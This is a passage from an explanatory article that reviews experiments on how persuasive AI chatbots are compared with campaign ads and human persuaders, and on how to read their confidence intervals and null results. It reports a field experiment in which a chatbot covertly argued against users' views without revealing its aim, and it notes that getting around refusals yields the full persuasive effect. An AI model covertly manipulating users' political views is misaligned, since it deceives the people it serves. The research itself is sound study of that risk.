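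The second experiment had 5,267 participants and used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three issues, and advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, which are closer to what campaigns run. The advertisements led by 0.1 percentage points in the share of people who supported the policy at all, with an interval of about 2 points on either side. On the full five-point scale, they led by 0.059 points (p = .018), which is equivalent to 1.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, with an interval of about 0.2 to 2.7.

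One analysis found the chatbots and the advertisements equally persuasive, while the other found a small but significant advantage for the advertisements. Counting supporters ignores anyone who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", so it usually has less power to detect a difference. The researchers' conclusion that the two were roughly equal is fair if a gap of 1 or 2 points doesn't matter. Either way, the results are good evidence that these chatbots were not much more persuasive than the advertisements.

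### Newer models pull ahead

Three of the researchers repeated the exercise with newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The first, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.

On the tuition policy, the four models raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points on average (standard error 0.9), and a human video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 (standard error 1.3). The difference is 6.8 points, with an interval of about 4 to 10 if the two estimates are treated as independent. Grok 4, the weakest of the four models, raised support by 18.8 points. In the first 2025 experiment, the chatbot and a longer human video each raised support for the same policy by about 13 points. Between the two experiments, the effect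 of the human videos barely changed, while the effect of the chatbots grew by about half.

The evidence is weaker on the other issue, the minimum wage. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the human video, so the researchers used the human result from their 2025 study. That result was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they reweighted it to match the new sample. The models' result was 13.6 points, which is 3.9 points above the original human result and 7.7 above the reweighted one.

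The second experiment, in November 2025, had no human group because the earlier models had already beaten the videos. According to the abstract, seven frontier models outperform standard campaign advertisements, but three of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, were never tested against one in the same experiment. It would be surprising if they had done worse than their predecessors, but GPT-5's results show that this is possible. GPT-5 gained 20.4 points with a plain instruction to persuade, but only 11.0 with an instruction to rely on information.

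Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability drove the increase in persuasiveness, but their design can't separate the effect of capability from that of other changes. In the second 2025 experiment, the prompt told Claude to build rapport and write at the level of a 13-year-old, and the chatbot typically wrote 281 words per conversation. In August 2025, the prompts were different and the chatbots typically wrote 614 words. Some of the improvement may come from letting the models write more.

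### Debaters and canvassers

The largest test against live human persuaders is the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, British adults chatted by text about one of ten policy positions with either a frontier model or a human persuader, and were not told which. To give the humans a better chance, the researchers let the debaters choose the issues for all the human groups and had most of the persuaders compete for prizes of up to £1,000.

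| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

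The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. Every debater had at least reached the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations over their careers. All four intervals lie above 3 points, so these leads would count as meaningful under most of the margins discussed earlier. AI was nearly three times as persuasive as random laypeople and about 55% more persuasive than the debaters.

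An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. However, persuaders held an average of 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group, so the estimates are noisy and the statistical model pulls them strongly towards the group average. The result is good evidence that people more persuasive than the AI are rare, but a few could still exist.

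A fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The abstract describes Claude as more than three times as effective. That ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1), because the canvassers' effect could be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference is held at 14.7 pence, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to about 11.

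These effects were measured straight after the conversation. The models' lead over human persuaders in the opinion experiments had shrunk to 1.5 points when the researchers asked again months later.

### Two nulls from the same study

The study also contains two non-significant results that look alike but support very different conclusions. Both concern the debaters.

Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In one test, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' average length and speed and compared it with debaters who had since received coaching. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6.

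This is strong evidence that the AI and the coached debaters were almost equally persuasive. The debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, and the published interval excludes a difference of more than about 17% of that in either direction. The 90% interval, recalculated from the published one, is about −1.4 to 1.4 points, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 25% of the debaters' effect, but not one with a margin of 10%.

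The AI tied with the coached debaters only when it was slowed. At its normal pace, it beat them by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7). The restriction also applied to each message rather than to the whole conversation. The slowed AI's chats averaged 6.4 turns and the debaters' 4.7, so the AI still wrote more per conversation, about 350 words to their 280. If the totals had been equal, the debaters might have been slightly more persuasive.

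The other null result concerns the coaching. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with an interval of −0.5 to 2.5 (p = .20).

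This result leaves open whether coaching helps. Coaching may have produced a gain of 2.5 points, which would be an improvement of about 30% on the debaters' original effect, and a debater would surely think that worth eight hours. A small loss is also possible. The interval does exclude a gain large enough to catch up with the AI, so the researchers are justified in writing that coaching did not close the gap.

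The two intervals are almost equally wide, at 3.3 and 3.0 points, but they lead to different conclusions because the claims are different. Concluding that the slowed AI and the coached debaters are about equal requires an interval that is narrow compared with a 10-point effect and roughly centred on zero. Concluding that coaching does nothing useful requires an interval that excludes every useful gain, and a useful gain from a day's coaching could be quite small.

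The coaching result is also less secure because the study compared the same debaters before and after coaching, with no uncoached debaters in the second experiment. Practice or a change in the participants could therefore have affected the result. The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points between the two experiments (the 6.0 differs from the table's 4.6 because it uses only the AI's results from the first experiment). This 1.9-point drop is larger than the estimated benefit of coaching, so some of it probably came from the AI doing slightly worse the second time.

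### Why speed matters

The researchers think AI is more persuasive than people mainly because it fits more information into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per chat at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was no longer significant.

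That last result is another null with a wide interval, which extends to a difference of as much as 3 points, depending on which conversations the analysis included. That is more than half of AI's lead over the debaters, so the number of claims could explain most of the lead but not all of it. Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and slowing the AI changed other things too, since people enjoyed the slowed chats less and felt less understood.

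In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Each extra point on a five-point rating of this strategy was associated with a change of 0.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale, with an interval of −0.3 to 0.7. That interval is narrow and includes zero, but the rating measures how prominent the evidence was rather than counting every claim. The ratings also come from another language model.

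### Which people?

In the first three 2026 experiments, the AI's effect was about 13 points whichever human group it was compared with. Its lead ranged from 4.6 to 8.2 points because some groups were more persuasive than others. A hypothetical older model with an effect of 7 points on the same task would have beaten the random laypeople, tied with the canvassers and tournament winners, and lost to the debaters. Researchers could therefore have accurately reported that the same model was more persuasive than people, equally persuasive or less persuasive, depending on which group they tested it against.

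A Stanford summary of the experiments by Bai and colleagues describes the early models as having reached an "everyday human" benchmark. That wording is more precise than "as persuasive as humans", which is easier to repeat but suggests a comparison with campaign professionals that the experiments did not make.

The rules of a comparison also affect its result. A video can't answer questions, so comparing a chatbot with an advertisement tests the format as much as the persuader. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-generated text. That was necessary for a fair comparison, but a campaign worker who texts voters could paste in prepared answers and might trail the AI by less. The canvassers also had to type to strangers, though much of their experience was probably in speaking. The study did not test friends, doctors and others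 whom people already trust, who might do better than any of these groups.

To judge risk, it is most useful to compare the AI with whoever would do the persuading without it. For a campaign that already pays people to text voters, that is a professional, so the relevant figure is close to the AI's 5.9-point lead over canvassers. A scammer or a small propaganda outfit may have no one else to do the persuading, so the relevant figure is the AI's whole effect of about 13 points. In that case, a tie between the AI and ordinary people would not be reassuring. The AI's tie with coached champion debaters, which it managed at a fraction of its normal speed, is even less so.

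## Can a narrow interval around zero still mislead?

A narrow interval around zero can still mislead. It shows that researchers would probably get a similar answer if they repeated the experiment with new participants, but it usually doesn't show what would happen with other messages, issues, prompts or newer models. If the design kept researchers from detecting an effect, they would miss it again in a larger repeat and get an even narrower interval.

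### Too few messages

Messages in the 2024 model-size experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues differed in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 3.42 points (interval 2.86 to 3.98).

Suppose an experiment compares one tailored message with one generic message. Each is a single draw from all the messages the model might have written. Chance in that draw adds √2 × 3.42 = 4.8 points to the standard error, if the researchers want to draw conclusions about tailored and generic messages in general. With n people and m messages in each group, the full formula is:

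SE = √(2 × SD²/n + 2 × 3.42²/m)

The table uses the same standard deviation of 25 points for individual answers as before.

| People per group | Messages per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 100,000 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 30 | 1.0 points |

Testing 30 different messages per group on 1,000 people gives a far more precise estimate of tailoring's average effect than testing one message per group on 100,000 people. But an ordinary analysis ignores how much messages vary in persuasiveness, so with 100,000 people and one message per group, it would give an interval of only 0.2 points on either side of the estimate. If tailored messages were really 3 points better on average, a random pair of messages would still show a tie or a loss for tailoring about 27% of the time.

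Messages from current models may vary less, but even if the figure were half of 3.42, the standard error with one message per group would still be 2.4 points.

The model-size experiment used 30 messages per model but only ten human ones, one for each issue. Variation between messages alone therefore adds about 2.4 points of uncertainty in either direction to any comparison between a model and the human baseline. The human messages had also persuaded people in an earlier study, whereas nobody had selected the models' messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found no model significantly more persuasive than this baseline, but the best models could still have had a modest advantage over ordinary human writing.

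A single message can also differ from the one it is compared with in ways unrelated to the hypothesis. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that using too few examples makes it unclear both what an experiment tested and how far its result applies. If the only tailored message happens to contain a weak statistic, a null result may reflect the statistic rather than the tailoring.

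Researchers disagree about how many examples are enough. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, an article on brain imaging, argues that the number of examples matters as much as the number of participants. It points out that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five people with five others, yet many compare five pictures with five others. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks five to ten well-chosen examples are often plenty. He sees the aim as checking that an effect has the cause the researchers propose, which depends more on whether the examples give consistent results than on the average effect.

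Simonsohn recommends plotting the result for each example separately. He reanalysed a study in which 105 students chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, an expansive pose made almost no difference to how often they chose Black partners (23% against 22%), and the original researchers concluded that pose had no influence. Yet students chose one man 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% in an expansive one. About half the differences for individual partners were significant, far more than the one in twenty expected by chance.

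The case for using many messages is stronger when testing a general claim about tailoring, because the claim is about an average and a model can easily write thousands of messages. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write a new message for each reader. This largely removes the problem of unusual messages, but it also means that the effect of each message can't be plotted. Their experiment was weaker in other ways, since it covered only four issues and used only one prompt for each kind of message.

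### No room to move

Very high initial support probably explains why no message clearly moved opinion on renewable energy in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment. Someone who already answers 100, the top of the scale, can't move up. If 40% of participants start at 100, and the others would gain 6 points from a generic message and 7 from a tailored one, the group averages rise by 3.6 and 4.2 points. The advantage of tailoring is then 0.6 points across all participants, compared with 1 point among those who could move up.

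A ceiling can also make an estimate look more precise, because answers near the top of the scale vary less. The interval for tailoring's advantage on renewable energy (−2.8 to 1.5) is narrower than those for digital privacy and NATO. An average weighted by precision therefore gives extra weight to renewable energy, even though we can learn little about tailoring from that issue.

The plain average of the four differences is −1.6 points, or −1.9 without renewable energy, so the ceiling didn't hide a benefit in this case. If anything, it made tailoring look slightly less harmful than it was on the other issues.

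Less extreme starting points matter too. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to change. If the researchers had sampled only mild supporters, they might have found less than half the lead they found among sceptics.

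Readers can check for a ceiling by looking at the control group's average and at whether any message changed opinion on the issue. Measures of the messages themselves can also hit a ceiling, as the task completion score did once the best models had perfect scores.

### Averages that hide a minority

An average advantage near zero could mean that tailoring does nothing for anyone, or that it works very well on a few people. The upper limit of 0.9 points in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment would allow 3% of readers to gain 30 points each while nobody else moved. The group that gained could be larger if tailoring put some other readers off.

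Hackenburg and Margetts looked for differences by gender, education, party, political engagement, religion and age. Only the age difference was significant, with tailored messages persuading people aged 46 or over more than younger people. This could easily be a false positive. With six independent tests and no real differences, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

Even a real age difference wouldn't show that tailoring works on older people, because they may have been easier to persuade with any message. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare the advantage of tailored over generic messages across age groups.

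The five non-significant tests are also weak evidence. The sample was balanced by sex, so the standard error for a difference between men and women is about twice the overall one. Even if the estimated effect of tailoring had been the same for both sexes, the interval for the difference would have extended 2.4 or 4.4 points on either side of zero, depending on which of the two standard errors calculated earlier is right. Tailoring could therefore have worked several points better on one sex without the experiment detecting it.

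In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues handled this more carefully by choosing 14 characteristics in advance and correcting for the number of tests. Only initial agreement and knowledge of the issue clearly changed AI's lead over people. The lead was 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th.

Susceptible people may not share any characteristic that researchers have measured. In principle, researchers could still detect that such people exist, because a treatment that moves only some people spreads the answers out. But if 3% of readers gained 30 points each, the standard deviation would typically rise only from 25 to 25.5 points, too little for most experiments to detect.

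Researchers could instead show each person both kinds of message on several issues. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on how people respond to AI advice, notes that testing the same person under several conditions can reveal how effects vary but also makes it easier for participants to guess what the researchers are testing. The experiment therefore put each participant in only one condition.

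### Noisy answers and the wrong outcome

Someone whose support for a policy is about 60 out of 100 may click 52 one day and 67 the next. Random errors like these roughly cancel out in a group average, so they don't bias an effect measured in points. They do widen its interval, so noise alone can't produce a narrow interval around zero on the points scale.

A narrow interval around zero can mislead when the effect is in standardized units, because measurement error shrinks the standardized effect. Suppose tailoring adds 3 points and the standard deviation is 25, so the standardized effect is 0.12. If poor questions add random error with a standard deviation of 25, the total standard deviation rises to about 35 and the effect falls to 0.085. If the margin is 0.1, researchers would conclude from a large enough study that the advantage is too small to matter if the questions were poor, but not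 if they were good.

Asking several questions reduces the problem. *Power Contours* describes how repeated measurement increases effect sizes and power, and gives the Spearman–Brown formula for how reliability grows. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's answers that reflects real differences between them. For k questions, each with reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

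If one question has a reliability of 0.5, averaging five such questions raises the reliability to 0.83 and the standardized effect by 29%. The microtargeting experiment used five questions per issue, the model-size experiment four, and the British chat experiments three. A study that uses a single question and reports only standardized effects deserves more suspicion.

A narrow interval can also mislead if the study measured the wrong outcome for the purpose. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured both support for petitions and whether people signed them. Across the 15 conditions of its first study, the amount participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on support (r = 0.87) but not with the effect on signing (r = −0.15, p = .59).

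That second correlation is a null result with a wide interval, about −0.6 to 0.4 by the standard formula for 15 data points. Noise in the estimated effects would also pull the correlation towards zero. Still, the whole interval is well below 0.87. In the second study, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. So finding no advantage on one outcome is weak evidence about the other.

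### Weak prompts

An experiment measures what a model did with particular instructions, which may be much less than it could do. Hackenburg and Margetts tested a single approach to tailoring, and readers barely noticed that the messages suited them. The interval around their result bounds the benefit of that approach, but a better prompt could produce a larger one.

In the 2025 British chat experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training had an effect of 15.9 points, 69% more than the average of 9.4. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted each conversation's effect from other conversations, so the higher figure doesn't just come from choosing lucky results.

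An earlier null result about training was less informative than it looked. Before the model-size experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a pilot with 2,325 people to compare four versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, each with different post-training. They found no significant differences and concluded that the choice of training examples had limited effect. But even if all 2,325 people had read a message, each version would have had only about 580 readers and 30 messages. By the formula above, the interval for the difference between any two versions would extend about 3.4 points on either side of the estimate, which is almost as large as the 3.5-point difference later found between the two versions of GPT-4o.

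Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model refuses one request in five and its refusals persuade nobody, the measured average effect falls from 6 points to 4.8. Someone who gets around the refusals gets the full 6 points. Readers should look for the refusal rate and for how many prompts and methods the researchers tried.

A critic can always imagine a better prompt, so the objection that elicitation was weak should count for less each time a serious attempt fails. None of the three ways of personalizing chats in the British experiments added more than 1 point. Weak elicitation is a good reason to doubt that the 2024 microtargeting result shows the limit of personalization, but a poorer reason to doubt that the British results do.

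### Old models

A confidence interval applies only to the model that the researchers tested, and models change quickly. GPT-4 wrote the microtargeting messages in July 2023, eleven months before the article appeared. The model may also have changed during the experiment. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that OpenAI's changes to GPT-4 around that time made it worse at some tasks, although others disputed this and OpenAI denied it.

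Less than eight months separated the two versions of GPT-4o in the British experiments. An interval 1 point wide may be accurate for the August version and still miss the March version's effect by more than 3 points.

Researchers can check whether a result still holds for newer models by testing the old model alongside the new one. The third British experiment did this by randomly assigning participants to one of four models, including both versions of GPT-4o. A more persuadable group of participants therefore can't explain the March version's higher score.

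Some findings may go out of date more slowly than others. A new model can be much more persuasive than an old one without gaining more from personal data, if its tailored and generic messages improve by about the same amount. A study's age therefore matters most for claims about how persuasive AI is overall or compared with people, whose abilities don't change with each model release.

### Errors that make effects look too large

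Demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want, mainly inflate comparisons with a control group. When both groups read persuasive messages, the inflation should be similar in each and mostly cancel out. But demand effects can still shrink a real difference between the messages. If one participant in five agrees with any persuasive message to please the researchers, those participants' answers don't depend on the message's quality, and a 1-point advantage shrinks to 0.8 points.

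The evidence suggests that demand effects are not a major problem in survey experiments. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. But "did not alter" may only mean that any change was not significant, so how reassuring the result is depends on the test's interval.

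In a follow-up survey in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). They argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain by participants telling researchers what they want to hear. That is a good argument for the remaining 1.9 points. Ordinary forgetting probably explains much of the 11-point drop, but the follow-up can't show how much of the original effect came from participants trying to please the researchers.

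Paid participants are also unusually attentive. The model-size experiment excluded people who failed an attention check, and conversations in the first 2026 experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. If only half of an audience would read a message without being paid, a 6-point effect would fall to 3 points, and a 1-point advantage to half a point. A precise null result from paid readers is therefore more reassuring, because the messages had a better chance of working than they would outside the experiment.

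Selective publication can exaggerate effects across a field. Noels and colleagues surveyed both peer-reviewed articles and preprints, but they could not find experiments that researchers never released. The missing studies may mostly be null results, as in other fields. In AI persuasion, however, a surprising null can attract news coverage, so the direction of the bias is less certain.

### What more participants can fix

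| Problem | Would more participants help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Few messages or issues | Hardly, if they see the same ones | More messages and issues, with an analysis that allows for their variation |
| Ceiling | No | Issues with moderate initial support |
| Susceptible minority | Yes, if researchers measure the right trait | A new sample to test subgroups named in advance |
| Noisy answers | Yes, for effects in points | Several questions per issue |
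| Weak prompts or refusals | No | Several methods, including training |
| Old model | No | A repeat with the old and new models together |
| Demand effects | No | Later surveys that seem unrelated |
| Unusual attention | No | Tests where people can ignore the message |
| Selective publication | Partly, since large studies exaggerate less | Publication of every preregistered test |

Researchers with a large budget therefore learn more if they spend some of it on variety. The British estimate that personalization adds 0.43 points is convincing partly because the experiments covered 707 issues, many models and three methods of personalization. An experiment with the same number of people chatting with one model about one issue could have produced an equally narrow interval, but that interval would have been much weaker evidence about personalization in general. Even the British experiments didn't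 cover models released after May 2025 or unpaid participants.

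## What does a near-zero effect in everyday use say about laboratory results?

A near-zero effect in everyday use shows that a persuasive chatbot changes few minds if people rarely give it a chance to persuade them. It doesn't show that the laboratory results were wrong. In the main experiment on this question, one openly persuasive conversation worked about as well as those in earlier survey experiments, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion had about a tenth of that effect. Much of the risk therefore depends on who can get people into a persuasive conversation.

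### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Joshua Kalla, a Yale political scientist who also co-wrote the campaign-contact review and the studies comparing chatbots with campaign videos, ran a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). He randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's original view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

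The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the overt conversation by 0.36. If the standard deviation is 25 points, as assumed earlier, those shifts equal about 0.9 and 9 points. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

In the third group, a single conversation shifted similar people's views by about as much as the 9.4-point average in the British chat experiments. This makes the small stealth effect much more informative, because we could otherwise have blamed it on stubborn participants or a policy that nobody changes their mind about.

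Kalla's abstract contains no confidence interval or group sizes, so the interval here is an approximation. It assumes three equal groups of about 1,053 people, no dropout and no adjustment for starting opinions:

SE = √(2/1,053) = 0.044 standard deviations

The 95% interval is then 0.034 ± 0.085, or −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations (−1.3 to 3.0 points). Adjusting for starting opinions would narrow the interval to −0.02 to 0.09 if they correlated at 0.8 with later ones. Without that adjustment, a 30% dropout rate would widen it to −0.07 to 0.14.

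All three intervals include zero, so the stealth result is probably null. They also exclude any effect close to 0.36. Depending on the interval, the stealth chatbot had at most a quarter to two-fifths of the effect of the overt conversation.

The title's phrase "little effect" is a safer claim than "no effect", but it still needs a margin, and the abstract doesn't give one. Under the first set of assumptions, the one-sided upper bound is 2.6 points, more than twice the 1.2 points by which an average 2016 campaign ad moved ratings of a candidate. So the experiment excludes a large effect but probably not one as large as a campaign ad's.

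### Being assigned a chatbot and being persuaded by it

The 0.034 is an average over everyone assigned to the stealth chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat effect. If the chatbot behaved normally for people who never raised the subject, then:

effect of assignment = share of people who had a persuasive exchange × average effect on those people

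The abstract doesn't give that share. The table shows what the result would imply for different values of it, in points and with the first approximate interval.

| Share who had a persuasive exchange | Average effect on those people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | −1.3 to 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.7 | −2.6 to 6.0 |
| 25% | 3.4 | −5.1 to 11.9 |
| 10% | 8.5 | −12.9 to 29.9 |

If the policy came up for only one person in ten, the hidden arguments could have been about as persuasive as the open conversation, and the average effect would still be near zero because most people never heard them. If it came up for everyone, the hidden arguments were much less persuasive, which is also plausible because a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't spend ten minutes presenting evidence for one side.

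The effect of the hidden arguments also had more time to wear off. Someone who discussed the policy in the first week had seven weeks to forget about it, whereas people in the third group presumably answered soon after their conversation. If about 40% of an effect remains after a month, a 9-point effect would have fallen to 3.6 points by then. The stealth effect of 0.9 points is a tenth of the original 9 points, but about a quarter of 3.6. Repeated exchanges would counter this decay by renewing the effect.

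A regulator who wants to know what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to oppose a policy needs the effect of assignment, because it accounts for how rarely the policy comes up. But that effect would change if the policy came up more often. People might ask about it every day in the week before a referendum, and a less restrained chatbot could raise it unprompted. The effect per exchange would help predict what would happen in those cases, but it can't be determined from the effect of assignment alone.

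### How much is left after months?

The 40% figure comes from the 2025 British chats. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after one month, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that chats about US presidential candidates moved support by nearly 4 points, and that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

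The longest follow-up is the September 2026 survey for the study of debaters and canvassers. This table compares it with the shorter ones. The second row gives the percentage of people who supported the policy, and the other rows use points on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Persuader and outcome | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of three immigration questions | 5 weeks | 9.1 | 5.2 | 57% |
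| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, support for tuition policy | 5 weeks | About 13 | About 5 | 38% |
| Frontier models, UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human persuaders, UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The first two rows come from the same conversations, so the share that remains depends a good deal on the question. The earlier election calculation used 38%, and using 57% would raise all its results by half.

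Hackenburg and colleagues accurately describe the human persuaders' later effect as no longer detectable, but its interval is −1.1 to 1.9 points, so the effect may not have disappeared. The AI's later effect was significant (0.4 to 3.3). Here the researchers also tested the difference between the two directly, and the AI was still 1.5 points ahead (0.5 to 2.4).

It is less certain that the AI's effect fades more slowly. If the human persuaders had also kept 14% of their effect, the remaining effect would have been 1.0 point, which is well inside their interval. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and it reached about 69% of the original participants. People returned at similar rates after talking to AI and to humans, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers accounted for uneven dropout.

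About four and a half months later, they also gave participants from the charity experiment a new £1 and another chance to donate. People who had talked to Claude gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval of −2.2 to 5.0 pence. This result is inconclusive. It rules out that more than about a third of Claude's original 14.7-pence lead survived, but it can't distinguish no lead from a lead of 2.1 pence, which is what would remain if 14% had survived, as with the AI's effect on opinions.

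Fading matters less when a persuader needs people to act only once. The charity kept the money from the first round, whatever people did in the second. Someone who transfers their savings to a scammer has lost them even if they regret it the next morning, and a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs its effect to last only one day.

Repeated conversations could also sustain an effect. If a monthly conversation always added 13 points and 40% of the total survived until the next one, the effect just after each conversation would rise towards 13 / (1 − 0.4), or about 22 points. The real figure would be lower, since people would hear the same arguments again and have less room to change their views. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. Kalla's experiment comes closest to answering it so far, but it tested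 repeated hidden exchanges rather than open ones.

### Reaching people and persuading them

To be persuaded in everyday life, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Chen and colleagues took this framework from the political scientist John Zaller and pointed out that nearly all AI persuasion experiments measure only acceptance. The researchers who run these experiments pay people to receive the message.

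To measure the first step, they bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot about politics for $1. The ads reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them (about 0.9%) typed at least two statements to the chatbot. If each conversation had the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks in their survey experiment, the ads would persuade about one person for every 2,300 who saw them (0.9% × 5%).

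Chen and colleagues then compared the cost of persuading one voter by different methods. They divided the cost of each conversation or ad view by the share of people it would persuade.

| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, recruited by unpaid Meta ad | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, recruited by Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
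| Chatbot, recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went toward getting people to talk. The $53 figure counts everyone who typed at least one statement, and it rises to about $73 if we count only people who typed at least two.

The chatbots look cheaper than the ads mainly because of one assumption. Chen and colleagues applied the lowest expert guess, 1%, to the ad's survey effect but supposed that the chatbot's effect would survive in full. If the surviving share of the ad's effect is d, its cost per persuaded voter is:

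$0.05 / (0.05 × d) = $1 / d

That gives $100 if 1% of the ad's effect survives. At the median guess of 14%, the ad costs about $7, far less than any of the chatbots. It is cheaper than all three whenever more than about 2% of its effect survives.

Some difference in treatment is fair, because a person who chooses to type replies is paying attention and a person waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But Chen and colleagues also found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real effect. The simulation is best read as favouring chatbots, and even then it doesn't show a dramatic cost advantage.

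Newer models would lower these costs somewhat. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models' immediate effect on support for the same tuition policy was about 50% larger. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost would fall to between $31 and $47 per persuaded voter. A campaign would save far more if it could start conversations at a tenth of the price.

This supports Felix Simon's main argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and considers it harder to get someone's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree, despite their findings about debaters. They note that exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, and that 14-minute conversations would be hard to reproduce without paying people.

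### When the AI starts the conversation

Kalla concludes that survey experiments "likely overstate" the risk to democracies because chatbots can't force users into overt persuasion. This is a good inference for assistants that people open to write a letter or plan a holiday. A 9-point effect in a survey poorly predicts how much a slanted assistant would shift its average user's views, at least on one economic policy over eight weeks.

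The inference is weaker for AI that contacts people first, because people don't have to bring up the subject themselves, though they can still hang up. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, describes an American experiment in which an AI phoned about 4,300 people and argued with them about politics. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the results depended on the topic and the person.

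According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns in the 2026 US midterms were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. In one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. If each person who replied moved by 13 points, as in the paid chats with frontier models, the average effect over everyone who got a text would be 0.2 points.

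The fair comparison is with the effects of other campaign methods outside a survey. If 14% of the average 2016 ad's 1.2-point effect remained outside the survey, that would also be about 0.2 points. The two figures rest on rough assumptions and concern different outcomes, and people who reply to a campaign text may be unusual. Still, AI texting isn't necessarily worse than the methods campaigns already pay for, even with a 98% failure rate at the first step.

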